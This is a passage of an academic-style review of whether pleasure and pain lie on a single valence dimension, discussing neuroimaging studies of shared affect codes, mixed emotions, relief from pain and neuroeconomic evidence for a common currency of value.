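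Shriver acknowledges the philosopher James Griffin's reply that if three units of pleasure offset one unit of pain, we can count those three units as one and restore the symmetry. Shriver answers that we should do this only if we have independent reason to think that pleasure and pain contribute to well-being in similar ways. But a stable exchange rate would itself be such a reason. If well-being were pleasure minus three times pain, pain would count for more, but the two would still combine into a single number.

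The imbalance could also have a cause unrelated to separate brain systems. *Why Pain Matters More than Pleasure for Well-Being* attributes it to how distracting pain is. A headache motivates someone to finish her work and lie down, but it also makes the work harder to finish. If this is right, pain is worse than an equal pleasure is good partly because of what it stops people from doing.

Shriver's most distinctive claim is that anyone who is suffering must want the suffering to stop, at least to some degree, whereas people can enjoy something without wanting it to continue. People and rats will also work for drugs or food that they don't seem to enjoy. If suffering is more closely connected to desire than pleasure is, the two are not mirror images.

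But researchers measure pleasure and pain differently. They can judge how much a rat enjoys sugar from its facial expressions, and how much it wants the sugar from how hard it works. With pain, they usually infer that an injection or injury has changed the unpleasantness from a change in how much the animal avoids the painful place. An experiment that uses avoidance to measure unpleasantness can't show one changing without the other. Morphine patients also provide little support for Shriver's view, because they say that the pain no longer bothers them, so they have lost both the unpleasantness and the desire for it to stop.

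Shriver concludes from this that researchers may sometimes be justified in making animals suffer to prevent greater suffering, but not just to make people who are already content a little happier. On his view, no number of people enjoying a new cosmetic could justify hurting the animals used to test it. However, he accepts that people often put up with pain for the sake of pleasure, and he finds it implausible that the two can't be compared at all within a life. So the currency claim could be true even if pleasure and pain depend on separate systems. Shriver also needs a further argument for why a trade that is reasonable within one life is wrong between lives.

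### A common code for unpleasant experiences

The most direct test of whether the brain represents the unpleasantness of pain in the same way as other unpleasantness is an experiment by Čeko and colleagues (2022), which Savalia and colleagues built on in their work on pleasant experiences. Čeko's team scanned 55 people while exposing them to painful heat, painful pressure, and unpleasant sounds and images, each at four levels of intensity. After each of the 96 stimuli, participants rated how much they wanted to avoid the experience in future, on a single scale for all four kinds.

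The researchers then looked for patterns across the whole brain that predicted the ratings. They built one common model for all four kinds of stimulus and a specific model for each kind, trained to ignore the other three. They tested each model on people whose data they had not used to build it. The table shows how well the models' predictions correlated with the ratings, and how the researchers divided up the variance that the models explained.

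| Stimulus | Correlation, common model | Correlation, specific model | Variance explained by common model only | By specific model only | By either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 0.66 | 0.60 | 31% | 23% | 32% |
| Pressure | 0.43 | 0.25 | 33% | 34% | 10% |
| Sounds | 0.31 | 0.38 | 34% | 29% | 5% |
| Images | 0.49 | 0.64 | 21% | 32% | 25% |

Čeko and colleagues conclude that common and specific codes contribute about equally to how bad an experience is. The percentages of variance they report are weaker evidence for this than they seem. The researchers calculated them separately for each person, after averaging that person's ratings at each intensity, which seems to leave only four data points for each kind of stimulus. With so few, two models that produced random numbers would on average explain about two-thirds of the variance, with a third unique to each model and none shared. The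 figures for pressure and sounds are close to this.

The correlations are better evidence for two reasons. Random predictions would give an average of zero, and the specific models mostly failed on the other kinds of stimulus, where their correlations were about a fifth as large on average. The heat pain model did not predict ratings of pressure pain well, and the pressure pain model did not predict ratings of heat pain well, so there may be several systems specific to pain rather than one.

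The common model drew on regions that respond to many kinds of emotional material, including the OFC, the amygdala, the ventral striatum and the front of the insula, and on pathways traditionally associated with pain. The specific models relied mostly on areas that process the relevant sense, such as the visual cortex for images. None of the regions examined carried only the common code.

They also tested the models on 401 new people from five other samples. The common model predicted ratings of heat (0.55), pressure (0.34) and images (0.32). It predicted how unpleasant people found the sound of a knife scraping a bottle in one sample (0.33) but not significantly in another (0.13), and it did not predict ratings of sounds that are upsetting because of what they mean, such as crying and gunshots (−0.07). The common code may therefore not cover everything people find unpleasant.

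A code common to four kinds of bad experience could still represent salience. To check this, the researchers showed the original participants pleasant images that were about as arousing as the unpleasant ones. The common model's output did not vary with how pleasant the images were. In a new sample of 95 people, the model's average response was 0.86 standard deviations to unpleasant images and 0.07 to pleasant ones. In another sample, it responded to painful heat but not to comfortable warmth. The common model therefore seems to measure something closer to badness than to intensity.

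Unpleasant images raised the model's output above its level for neutral images, but pleasant images left it about the same. If the output tracked a full valence axis, pleasant images should have lowered it. Čeko and colleagues take this result as evidence against a single dimension and for separate systems for negative and positive feeling.

One of their results complicates this. They trained further models on images alone, one to predict how unpleasant the bad images were and another to predict how pleasant the good ones were. Each model worked on its own kind of image but not on the other, which they describe as a double dissociation. However, when they applied the unpleasantness model to the good images, its predictions correlated with pleasantness at −0.41. Sagar and colleagues ran the same kind of test on smells, but here a single axis from unpleasant to pleasant should give a negative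 correlation, because the model predicts unpleasantness. The reverse test gave only −0.11, so the results support a single axis only slightly, but they aren't evidence against one.

The experiment also used a limited range of pleasant stimuli. Apart from the warmth, which may not have been especially pleasant, they were all images. A picture of a beach may be too mild to lower a signal that a burn raises. Lee and colleagues' scans of people tasting capsaicin and chocolate come closer to comparing pain with a bodily pleasure.

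### A common code for pleasant experiences

Savalia and colleagues applied the same method to money, social media clips, music and happy memories. They asked people how much they wanted to have each experience again, rather than how much they wanted to avoid it. In results they presented in 2025, brain activity reliably indicated which kind of experience a person was having, but not how intense it was. The models specific to each kind of experience predicted the ratings reliably. The evidence for a common model was mixed, because the common model predicted ratings of music and clips better than ratings of money and memories, although people had rated money and memories as more positive.

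A preprint that appears to describe the same experiment, *Neural representations and functional connections underlie distinct and shared positive affect*, is more favourable to a common code. It reports that patterns spread across many brain areas, including the OFC, predicted positive feeling across all four kinds of experience, while smaller sets of areas linked to the senses predicted it for particular kinds of experience. Čeko and colleagues found much the same arrangement for unpleasant experiences.

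To show that the brain has a single valence axis, researchers would need to find more than a common code for good things and a common code for bad things. They would also need to show that the pattern for wanting to avoid a burn weakens as people enjoy a piece of music more, and that the pattern for wanting to hear the music again weakens as a burn gets worse.

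## Whether pleasant and unpleasant are opposites in experience

Pleasant and unpleasant could be opposites in experience even if the brain has separate cells for good and bad. If the neurons that produce feelings respond only to the difference between the two, a person will never feel good and bad at the same time. The bipolarity claim about experience therefore needs its own evidence, which comes mostly from what people report. The shared-feeling claim also depends on experience, because it is about what people find when they compare one pleasure with another.

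### Two models of feeling

In the psychologist James Russell's circumplex model, a person's feeling at any moment is a single point on a map with two axes, one running from unpleasant to pleasant and the other from calm to activated. In *Can People Feel Happy and Sad at the Same Time?*, Larsen, McGraw and Cacioppo (2001) cite an estimate that happy and sad lie about 170 degrees apart on this map, which makes them almost exact opposites. Russell and Carroll (1999) added that the two exclude each other, so anyone who is even slightly happy is not sad at all.

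Cacioppo and Berntson proposed an alternative, the evaluative space model, in 1994. They think one process responds to opportunities and another to threats. Usually one rises as the other falls, but one can change alone, or both can rise together. An antelope at a waterhole where lions hunt needs to register both the water and the lions. They expect states in which both processes are strongly active to be unpleasant and brief, because an animal motivated to both approach and withdraw does not know what to do.

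The two models therefore make the same predictions about most of life, in which people feel either good or bad, but differ on whether someone can ever feel happy and sad at once.

### How ratings can make opposites look independent

When people rate their happiness and sadness separately, the two ratings are often only weakly related. One would expect this even if Russell were right, though it seems to count against him.

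Suppose equal numbers of people are at each whole number from −3 to +3 on a single line from sad to happy. Someone at +2 reports a happiness of 2 and a sadness of 0, and someone at −3 reports a happiness of 0 and a sadness of 3. Nobody is both happy and sad, and everyone reports accurately. The correlation between the two ratings is −0.58 rather than −1, because everyone on the happy side reports zero sadness, however happy they are. Now suppose that half the people at each point tend to agree with whatever a questionnaire asks, so they add 1 to both ratings. The correlation weakens to −0.32, and random errors would weaken it further.

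The rating scale can also make feelings look mixed when they are not. Carroll and Russell gave people a seven-point scale with "not happy" at one end and "happy" at the other, and asked them to label the points in between. Everyone put a negative emotion such as "sad" at the lowest unlabelled point, and most put "neutral" near the middle. A person who feels nothing in particular might therefore mark 4 for happiness and 4 for sadness, which a researcher would read as moderately mixed feelings. Carroll and Russell avoided this by first asking people whether they felt happy at all, and asking how happy only if they said yes. With these questions, only 11% reported feeling both happy and sad.

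A third problem is that some well-known questionnaires measure a mixture of valence and arousal. One has a "positive" scale for states such as excitement and a "negative" scale for states such as distress, both high in arousal. The positive score is roughly arousal plus valence, and the negative score is roughly arousal minus valence. If imagining a lottery win raised both arousal and valence by 1, the positive score would rise by 2 and the negative score would not change. The two scores would look independent even though the person's valence had moved along a single axis. Larsen and colleagues describe an experiment that found this pattern.

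### Happy and sad at the same time

Larsen and colleagues asked Carroll and Russell's stricter questions, but on occasions likely to produce mixed feelings. They surveyed people entering or leaving a cinema showing *Life Is Beautiful*, a film in which a father uses comedy to hide the horror of a concentration camp from his son. They also surveyed students who were moving out of their dormitories or had just graduated, and compared them with students on ordinary days.

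| Occasion | People in the analysis | Happy and sad before the film or on an ordinary day | Happy and sad on the occasion itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving the film | 177 | 10% | 44% |
| Moving out | 192 | 16% | 54% |
| Graduating | 115 | 20% | 50% |

A habit of saying yes cannot easily explain these increases, because it should also have led more people to report other opposites together, such as calm and tense, and it did not.

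Another result from the film study fits Russell's model better. Only 8% of people leaving the cinema said they were both pleased and displeased, about the same as before the film (6%). Larsen and colleagues suspect that people used these words to judge the film, and dropped the words from the later studies. But "pleased" and "displeased" are closer to plain valence than "happy" and "sad" are. Sadness also involves a sense of loss, and people can enjoy being moved to tears. Some of those leaving the cinema may have felt both happy and sad without feeling both good and bad.

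Russell's alternative explanation is that people can judge several things at once even though they have only one overall feeling. *The CODA Model*, a review of emotional responses to music, applies this to a listener who likes how a song sounds but disapproves of its message. Similarly, a graduate might think her degree is good and leaving her friends is bad, and report both judgements as feelings. Larsen and colleagues asked people how they felt "right now, at this very moment", which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

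### Whether people switch quickly between feelings

Another reply is that people alternate between happiness and sadness too quickly to notice. A questionnaire that takes a minute to complete cannot detect such switching. The questions might even cause it, if "Do you feel happy?" makes a graduate think of her degree and "Do you feel sad?" makes her think of leaving her friends. Larsen and colleagues answer that ordinary days also contain good and bad things, so the questions should produce mixed reports on those days too. But a graduation gives people much stronger reasons for both feelings than an ordinary day does.

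Larsen and colleagues also cite an experiment in which rats tasted a mixture of sugar and bitter quinine. The rats showed vigorous signs of both liking and disliking it, which suggests that both processes were active. But the signs alternated rapidly, so the experiment supports the switching hypothesis just as well.

*Eliciting mixed emotions*, a 2015 meta-analysis, found that experiments consistently produce reports of mixed emotions. It also cites evidence that the accompanying bodily responses are not just those of the component emotions. Vaccaro, in *Mixed emotions*, describes one such case, in which things that were both disgusting and funny produced different patterns of heart rate and skin conductance from disgust or amusement alone. However, an fMRI study of disgusting humour found brain activity that resembled the activity for disgust alone.

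Vaccaro thought that averaging brain activity over time might have hidden a distinct pattern, so he looked at how activity changed from moment to moment. In the version of the experiment reported in *The neuroscience of ambivalent and ambiguous feelings* (Vaccaro, 2023), 20 people in a scanner watched *One Small Step*, a short animated film about a girl who becomes an astronaut after the death of the father who encouraged her. They then watched it again outside the scanner and pressed buttons to mark when they had felt positive, negative or mixed the first time. They almost never reported going straight from positive to negative or back, and usually passed through a mixed or neutral period in between.

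Vaccaro reasoned that if mixed feelings are switches between good and bad, brain patterns from different mixed moments should resemble each other no more than they resemble the patterns from purely positive or negative moments. The insula fit this prediction, with consistent patterns for positive and for negative feelings but not for mixed ones. However, mixed feelings had their own consistent pattern in the vmPFC and the anterior cingulate cortex. Vaccaro concludes that these two regions represent a mixed feeling as a single, stable state.

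But fMRI is too slow to rule out quick switching between good and bad feelings. Suppose two voxels have activity levels of 2 and 0 when a person feels good, and 0 and 2 when she feels bad. If she switches several times a second, the scanner will record a steady 1 and 1, a pattern unlike either of the other two. Vaccaro accepts that nobody may ever be able to rule out switching completely.

The statistical test may also have made the patterns look more consistent than they were. Brain scans taken a few seconds apart tend to be alike whatever a person is feeling, and people reported mixed feelings in stretches. Vaccaro compared the real data with data whose time points he had shuffled at random, which breaks up these stretches. The scenes on the screen could also have contributed to the consistency, since the visual cortex had consistent patterns for all three kinds of feeling. Neither problem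 explains why the insula gave a different result for mixed feelings, so the differences between regions are more convincing than the consistency within any one region.

### Pain that people rated as pleasant

Mixed feelings also make it harder to interpret an experiment in which pain seemed to become pleasant. In *The importance of context*, Leknes, Berna and colleagues (2013) applied four-second bursts of heat to the forearms of 16 volunteers. In one session, a cue warned of harmless warmth, but half the time a moderately painful heat of about 49°C came instead. In the other session, the cue warned of intense pain, but half the time the same moderate heat came instead. An arrow appeared as the heat began, so the volunteers knew at once whether they had been unlucky or lucky.

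Participants rated the heat on a scale from −5 (very painful) to +5 (very pleasant). Moderate heat averaged −1.2 when the alternative was warmth and +1.1 when it was intense pain. They also rated, on a separate scale, how they felt about the outcome given what might have happened, and that average rose from −0.8 to +2.3.

The pain itself may have become pleasant, or it may have stayed unpleasant while the volunteers also felt relieved. For example, if the heat felt like −1 and the relief like +2, a volunteer who combined them would answer +1. Leknes and colleagues told the volunteers to rate only the sensation on the first scale, but acknowledge that a two-ended scale could hide a mixture of pleasure and pain. The more a volunteer's feelings about the outcome improved, the more their rating of the sensation tended to improve (a correlation of 0.70). This could be because relief made the heat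 feel better or because volunteers had trouble keeping the two ratings separate.

The heat seems to have hurt less. After each session, volunteers rated how painful it had been, and the average fell from 5.3 to 3.4. Their skin conductance response was smaller, and so was activity in parts of the insula and anterior cingulate cortex that usually respond to pain. But 3.4 is still well above the average of 1.0 they gave harmless warmth, so most of them probably felt some pain. Weaker pain would bring the pleasantness rating closer to zero, but something pleasant had to push it above zero, and that was probably relief.

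The brain scans do not show whether the heat itself became pleasant. Activity in the vmPFC and medial OFC was higher when the heat came as a relief, but the arrow appeared at the same time as the heat, so this activity could have been a response to the arrow's good news rather than to the heat. Researchers could show the arrow several seconds before the heat and ask for separate ratings of pleasure and pain. If the pleasure rating rose while the pain rating stayed above zero, relief would have added pleasure without eliminating the pain.

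### Whether all pleasures share a feeling

Even if good and bad exclude each other, pleasant experiences might have no feeling in common. A hot bath, a joke and a victory are all pleasant, but it is hard to find a feeling that all three share. Philosophers call this the heterogeneity objection to the shared-feeling claim. In *The Unity and Commensurability of Pleasures and Pains*, Ole Martin Moen traces the objection to Plato and quotes modern versions. Fred Feldman, for example, compares the warm, drowsy pleasure of sunbathing with the cool, invigorating pleasure of a cold beer and finds them nothing alike.

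The objection applies to unpleasant experiences too. Boredom, guilt and a paper cut seem to have little in common, and even bodily pains differ from one another, since they may throb, stab or burn. Unpleasant feelings also differ in their effects. *Levels of Valence* (2013) cites evidence that anger makes risks seem smaller while fear makes them seem larger.

Brain imaging gives the objection a little support. *Dynamic brain connectivity predicts emotional arousal during naturalistic movie-watching* suggests that the pleasure of witty banter in *Sherlock* might differ in feel and brain activity from the pleasure of a football victory in *Friday Night Lights*. But this is only one possible explanation for why it is hard to find a valence code that holds across films.

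Moen takes the objection seriously but points out that people also treat pleasures as if they had something in common. Children do not need to learn rules for telling which experiences are pleasant. People can say that a headache is worse than a pinprick, and that the first few slices of bread are pleasant, the next few neutral and any more unpleasant. A good theory has to explain how people make these judgments about experiences that seem so different.

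### Pleasures as experiences people want

The first reply to the objection is that pleasures are alike in being wanted. In Chris Heathwood's version, a sensation is a pleasure if the person wants it for its own sake while she is having it. The bath and the joke can then both be pleasures even if they feel completely different, and the stronger of two pleasures is the one she wants more.

The view that pleasure depends on wanting explains some hard cases well. Many adults enjoy coffee that they hated as children, although it seems to taste much the same. On this view, they enjoy it now because their desires have changed, even if the taste has not. The view also fits patients on morphine who say they still feel pain but no longer mind it.

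Moen thinks the view that pleasure consists in wanting gets the explanation backwards, because people want pancakes for the pleasure of eating them. On that view, he argues, "I want pancakes because they are pleasant" means only "I want pancakes because I want them". Heathwood's version partly answers this by distinguishing two desires. Someone can want pancakes now because she expects to want their taste while eating them. The same distinction helps with Moen's objection that people sometimes get what they have long desired without the pleasure they expected. Someone might want a holiday for months, but not want the experiences she has once she is there.

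Cases in which people want an unpleasant sensation are harder to explain. A masochist might want pain, although a defender could reply that the pain is pleasant to him. Curiosity is a clearer case. Someone who has heard how foul a fruit tastes may want the taste for its own sake, find it as foul as promised, and still want to go on tasting it for a moment. On Heathwood's view, the taste would be a pleasure. He could reply that the person wants the knowledge and not the taste, but it is not obvious how to separate the two.

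Leknes and colleagues' experiment shows why the kind of wanting matters. Their volunteers surely preferred moderate heat to intense heat, but most would presumably have preferred no painful heat at all. If preferring an experience to the likely alternative were enough to make it pleasant, almost any pain could count as a pleasure. A wanting theory needs a neutral point to compare the experience with, and it is unclear what that should be.

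### A subtle feeling in every pleasure

A second reply is that every pleasure contains the same feeling, but people overlook it because the experience contains so much else. Moen finds a version of this view in Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism. On Moen's reading, Bentham thinks a bath produces sensations of heat and wetness and also a feeling of pleasure, the same one that a joke produces. Moen compares this to how a thermometer can respond to sunlight, boiling water or ice but registers them all on one scale.

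Moen borrows several objections from other philosophers. Stuart Rachels points out that a person who jams her finger seems to feel one thing, a pain in the finger, rather than a neutral sensation plus a separate feeling of badness. William Alston argues that a separate feeling of pleasure should draw attention away from its cause, but people usually become more absorbed in an activity the more they enjoy it.

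Rachels's objection is not decisive, because an experience that seems simple can have parts. The flavour of a strawberry seems simple, but most of it disappears when people hold their noses. Similarly, morphine may remove the unpleasantness of pain and leave the sensation.

When Moen eats chocolate while pinching a finger, he finds that he can feel mild pleasure and mild pain at the same time, in different parts of his experience. A person with only one internal thermometer could not feel both at once, because the thermometer would show a single reading for both. Bentham could reply that people have several thermometers, but Moen thinks the theory would then lose the simplicity that made it attractive.

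The simplest version of the second reply is Aaron Smuts's view that pleasant experiences are those that feel good, and that feeling good cannot be analysed further. He may be right, but his view will not persuade someone who has compared enjoying a bath with enjoying a joke and found no common feeling.

### Pleasantness as a dimension

Moen defends a third view, that pleasantness is a dimension along which experiences vary. He takes the idea partly from Shelly Kagan, who compares pleasantness with loudness. A symphony, rainfall and birdsong sound very different, but each is loud to some degree. Loudness is a dimension along which sounds vary, not a kind of sound or an extra sound. In the same way, the experiences of the bath and the joke could both be pleasant without containing any additional feeling.

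This view fits most of the cases. The jammed finger produces one experience, towards the unpleasant end of the dimension. The taste of coffee can move from one side to the other as a child grows up. The chocolate and the pinch can have different positions at the same time, just as a loud sound and a quiet one can. Moen also argues from evolution that consciousness could guide behaviour only if experiences felt good or bad from the start. He calls this argument speculative, and it assumes that consciousness had no other useful effect, such as helping animals combine information from different senses.

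Moen's view also suggests a way to reconcile mixed feelings with bipolarity. Russell places a person as a whole at one point between unpleasant and pleasant, whereas Moen gives each experience its own point and allows a person to have several experiences at once. A graduate could feel pride at +6 and sadness at −4, and neither feeling would be both pleasant and unpleasant. Larsen and colleagues' results would then count against Russell's version of bipolarity but not Moen's. A single experience that was both pleasant and unpleasant in the same respect, as the bittersweet taste of dark chocolate might be, would be harder to reconcile with Moen's view.

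Kagan's comparison with loudness shows that very different experiences can share a dimension, but not that pleasures do. Anyone can hear that a symphony is louder than birdsong, and can hear what the difference consists in. The heterogeneity objection is that people cannot find anything similar when they compare the pleasure of a bath with the pleasure of a joke.

Moen could answer that people don't need to be able to pick out a common feeling. They can usually tell which of two strangers is older without being able to name a visible feature that all old faces share. Their failure to find a common feeling in the bath and the joke is therefore weak evidence against a common dimension. For the same reason, the ability to rank pleasures is weak evidence of a shared feeling. People can also adjust a light until it seems as intense as a sound, although brightness and loudness feel nothing alike.

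A common dimension therefore does not require a common feeling that people can detect. But if the dimension isn't something people feel, Moen has to say what puts the bath and the joke on the same dimension. With faces, the answer is the number of years a person has lived. With pleasures, it might be how much the person wants the experience to continue, but that would return to the first reply, which Moen rejects. He thinks pleasantness belongs to the experience itself, so he seems to need a difference that people can feel, even if they find it hard to isolate.

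One way to look for a feeling that pleasant experiences share is to change how pleasant an experience is while keeping everything else about it as constant as possible. Someone could eat slice after slice of the same bread and notice what changes as she stops enjoying it, then do the same with a joke she hears ten times in a row. If the same thing seemed to fade from both experiences, this would be some evidence for a shared feeling. But she might notice only that she no longer wanted the bread or the joke, which Heathwood would also expect.

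## Whether choosing requires a common currency

People can choose between a bath and a joke even if the two pleasures feel nothing alike. According to the currency claim, their brains convert both into one quantity and pick the option with more of it. The usual argument for this has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Animals, including people, trade unlike goods and harms against each other. Someone may accept an electric shock for five dollars but not for one.
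2. If a chooser's trades are consistent, a single utility function describes them. The function gives each option a number, and the chooser always takes the option with the highest number.
3. Therefore the brain computes such a number and uses it to choose.

David McFarland and Richard Sibly gave an early version of the argument in *The behavioural final common path* (1975). An animal cannot drink and run away at the same time, so the two tendencies must compete, which requires a common measure of strength. In their model, an animal that is slightly thirsty beside a pond and one that is very thirsty far from a pond could be equally inclined to drink. Their model does not include feeling. In *Pleasure: the common currency* (1992), the physiologist Michel Cabanac proposed that people settle conflicts between motivations by maximising pleasure. He drew on experiments in which people traded the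 discomfort of cold against the fatigue of walking on a treadmill.

In *The root of all value* (2012), Levy and Glimcher reviewed brain imaging studies and argued that the vmPFC and OFC represent the subjective value of very different rewards on one scale. Value in this sense is whatever guides choice, whether or not anyone feels it, so they could be right even if Cabanac was wrong about pleasure.

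### Choosing without a currency

*Representations of Value in the Brain* (2015) calls a single scale of value a central axiom of economic models of choice, and explains that anyone who assumes it will expect to find abstract value signals somewhere in the nervous system. But the axiom does not establish that these signals exist. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) recall the economist Milton Friedman's comparison with a billiards player, who makes excellent shots as if he understood geometry, though he may know none. Economists can likewise predict choices by treating people as if they calculated values on a single scale, but claiming that the brain does this requires evidence that the calculation takes place.

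Suppose a woman is choosing between three flats and has scored each from 1 to 3 for location, cheapness and size, where 3 is best. Flat A scores (3, 2, 1), flat B (2, 1, 3) and flat C (1, 3, 2). She compares two flats at a time and takes the one that scores higher on more attributes.

| Comparison | Better location | Cheaper | Larger | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | A | A | B | A |
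| B or C | B | C | B | B |
| C or A | A | C | C | C |

She prefers flat A to flat B, B to C, and C to A. No utility function can describe her preferences, because it would have to give A a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A. Each choice is still quick and sensible. But she could pay a small fee to swap B for A, another to swap A for C, and a third to swap C for B, and end up with the flat she started with and less money.

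A researcher could infer from her inconsistency that she has no common currency. But a chooser without one can also be consistent. Suppose she goes by location, considers cheapness only if two flats tie on location, and considers size only if they tie on both. She now prefers A to B, B to C and A to C. The formula 100 × location + 10 × cheapness + size gives the flats 321, 213 and 132, and it correctly predicts every choice she could make between flats scored in this way. Yet she never calculates these totals, and she chooses among these three flats by looking only at location.

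In a brain scan, activity that tracked only location would correlate with the formula's numbers at more than 0.99, so a researcher could easily mistake it for a value signal. The psychologists Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, cite a demonstration of this problem, in which a simple rule that uses only the attribute on which the options vary most makes many of the same predictions as a standard utility model.

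A woman who always put location first would pay any price for a slightly better street. Few people are like that, and most would accept a somewhat worse location for enough money. But even this kind of trade does not require a total for each option, as the choice between the beach and the book showed. Hayden and Niv cite laboratory studies in which people had to uncover information about their options piece by piece. They tended to check one attribute across all the options before moving on to the next attribute. People who compare attributes directly would be expected to search this way, but people who keep a running total for each option might do so too.

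### Money, food and trinkets

Choices cannot settle the matter, so researchers have looked for a brain signal that responds in the same way to the value of different goods. Bartra, McGuire and Kable (2013) combined the results of 206 fMRI studies of subjective value and found that activity in the vmPFC and the ventral striatum rose with the value of both money and primary rewards such as food. *Neural Substrates of Food Valuation and Its Relationship With BMI* took its brain regions from this meta-analysis. These also included the anterior cingulate cortex and the front of the insula, where Bartra and colleagues had found both positive and negative relationships with value, a pattern that a region tracking salience would produce.

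The meta-analysis shows where a common currency might be, but it doesn't show that one exists, because money and food could activate separate cells in the same part of the vmPFC, as pleasant and unpleasant events do in the amygdala.

McNamee, Rangel and O'Doherty (2013) scanned people evaluating food, money and trinkets. Using cross-decoding, they found that part of the medial prefrontal cortex encoded value in the same way for different kinds of item. Lower down, in the medial orbitofrontal cortex, separate patches encoded value only for food or only for trinkets. Chikazoe and colleagues found a similar mixture of shared and specific codes for pictures and tastes.

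This is better evidence for conversion, though it covers only things people like. Prices may also have helped to create the shared code. *Mapping the Neural Basis of Neuroeconomics with Functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (2024) summarises an earlier experiment with money, trinkets and snacks, in which Chib and colleagues measured value as willingness to pay. Someone who prices a mug and a chocolate bar in an experiment converts both into money because the researchers asked her to, and she might not do so when choosing what to have for breakfast.

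Walasek and Brown describe another result, whose usual interpretation they reject. Activity towards the back of the vmPFC and OFC tracked the rate at which people exchanged money for views of attractive faces. Activity that tracks an exchange rate comes closer to showing a common currency than activity that merely responds to both goods.

### One good signalled by two senses

Dang, Antono and colleagues (2024) studied whether the value code depends on the sense through which people learn about a reward. In *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex*, 20 people chose between two tones, two coloured checkerboards, or a tone and a checkerboard. Some choices paid money, and participants had to learn from experience which option was paying more often. The researchers estimated each option's value to a participant at each moment from its past payments,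 giving the most weight to recent ones. These estimates predicted 74% of choices.

In the vmPFC, activity followed the value of tones and of checkerboards in largely the same place. In the left OFC, it followed the value of tones in one patch and of checkerboards in another about two centimetres away. A classifier trained to recognise value from one sense also worked for the other in the vmPFC, but not in the OFC.

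The separation in the OFC is less certain than this suggests. The tone patch responded more strongly to the value of tones than of checkerboards (0.57 against 0.47), and the checkerboard patch did the reverse (0.60 against 0.50). The overall pattern was statistically significant, but neither difference was significant by itself.

The code that sights and sounds share in the vmPFC may represent which option a person is about to take, not how much it is worth. In a control task with the same tones and checkerboards, participants followed a coloured signal to repeat their last choice or switch, so they had no reason to think about value. The value signals in the OFC disappeared, but the vmPFC was still active in much the same place. Dang and colleagues conclude that the vmPFC represents the final choice, whether or not value informed it.

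The experiment also used only money as a reward. The tones and checkerboards both signaled money, so the brain did not have to convert between different kinds of reward. *Common Sense in Choice*, in which people saw or heard descriptions of lotteries, has the same limitation. Both studies bear more on the supramodality claim than on the currency claim.

### Accepting shocks for money

A stricter test of conversion is to have people weigh a good against a harm. In *The neural signature of the decision value of future pain* (2022), Coll, Slimani and colleagues scanned 57 people as they considered offers that combined one of ten levels of electric shock with one of ten amounts of money. Participants could get the money only by taking the shock. The researchers built a model that used activity across the brain to predict how strong the offered shock was. The model's output also predicted whether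 participants would accept the offer.

QPRN's *The decision value of future pain*, a summary by a Quebec network of pain researchers, describes two components of the pattern. In one, activity rose with both money and pain, which is a salience signal. In the other, activity rose with money and fell with pain. The ventral striatum showed this signed response. In a McGill University news release, Mathieu Roy, the paper's senior author, compares it to a dimmer switch and calls it "almost a common currency".

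The signed response seems to combine money and pain into a single sum, as the currency claim requires. But the scanner would record the same response if some striatal cells fired more for money and others fired less for pain, without any cell combining the two. The signal could also reflect how ready a person is to say yes, since money makes people readier and pain makes them less ready. Researchers could test this using offers that a participant always accepts. If she never refuses $8 or $10 for a mild shock, she is probably about equally ready to accept both, but $10 is worth more. A value signal should be higher for the $10 offer, while a readiness signal should be about the same for both.

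Coll and colleagues also found that the pattern for future pain partly resembled the one for monetary rewards and overlapped with the one for unpleasant pictures. It was distinct from the pattern for shocks that people felt. This fits the idea that the brain puts good and bad on one scale only when it predicts them.

People only looked at the offers and the unpleasant pictures, but they felt the shocks. The pattern for felt pain may instead have differed because it included sensations such as the shock's location, strength and sting, even if the brain represented the badness of real and expected shocks in the same way. Čeko and colleagues' common model of unpleasantness would make a fairer comparison, because they built it to predict ratings across pain, sounds and images.

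### Prices that depend on what else is on offer

Slimani, Rainville and Roy (2021), in *The aversive value of pain in human decision-making*, offered people money to accept shocks that ranged from barely painful to the most they would tolerate. One group received offers of up to $5 and another up to $10. The second group demanded more money for the same pain. If the brain had a fixed exchange rate between pain and money, both groups would have demanded the same amount. An earlier abstract, *The price of pain* (2018), reports three groups of 30 volunteers for the project, who received the shocks on the ankle.

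Walasek and Brown cite a similar result from Vlaev and colleagues, who sold people relief from pain. The amount people paid depended strongly on how much money they had available, and it also depended on how intense their other recent pains had been.

These results make it unlikely that people look up a permanent value for pain. They are less damaging to Sripada's version of the currency claim, which requires a single dimension for all the options but not a fixed exchange rate. A shop can change its prices every morning and still list them all in pounds. The brain might set a value for pain from the range of offers, then use that value until the range changes.

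Slimani and colleagues also found that people were slow to accept very painful shocks whatever the reward, which is harder to explain with a single net value. If only net value mattered, a large enough reward should have made people accept a severe shock as quickly as a mild one with a small reward. Slimani and colleagues suggest that a more automatic tendency to avoid pain may also influence the decision. If so, a common currency might determine what people choose without being the only influence on how they choose.

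### Options that may not be comparable

Walasek and Brown think there is no universal scale. On their view, people can compare options only with respect to a "covering value", such as teaching ability. Suppose two candidates apply for a university job. One has an h-index (a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work) of 62 and a teaching score of 4 out of 10. The other has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. If research and teaching are separate covering values, nothing determines whether the first candidate's 22-point lead in h-index outweighs the second's 3-point lead in teaching.

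People can still make trade-offs within a covering value. Being outgoing and being conscientious may both make someone a better teacher, so a lot of one can make up for a little less of the other. Between covering values, Walasek and Brown think people can use only rankings, so they must either choose by one covering value or count how many each option wins.

This would explain some of the inconsistency in people's choices. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining voters' rankings into a consistent overall ranking can meet all of a short list of reasonable conditions, including that a third option should not affect the order of the other two and that no single voter should always get their way. Walasek and Brown treat each attribute as a voter. In one of their examples, three flats differ on seven attributes. The first flat is best on three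 and the others on two each, so the first wins. When the second is withdrawn, the third beats the first on four of the seven. The cycle between flats A, B and C is a simpler case of the same problem.

But rankings leave out how far apart the candidates are. Suppose the first candidate's h-index is 41 instead of 62, and her teaching score is 1 instead of 4. She still ranks first for research and second for teaching, but almost any committee would now be more inclined to hire her rival. Walasek and Brown could reply that such a large gap in teaching makes the committee choose by teaching alone. But if the committee switches to teaching because the gap there is large and the gap in research is small, it seems to have compared the two gaps, which should be impossible if the values are incommensurable.

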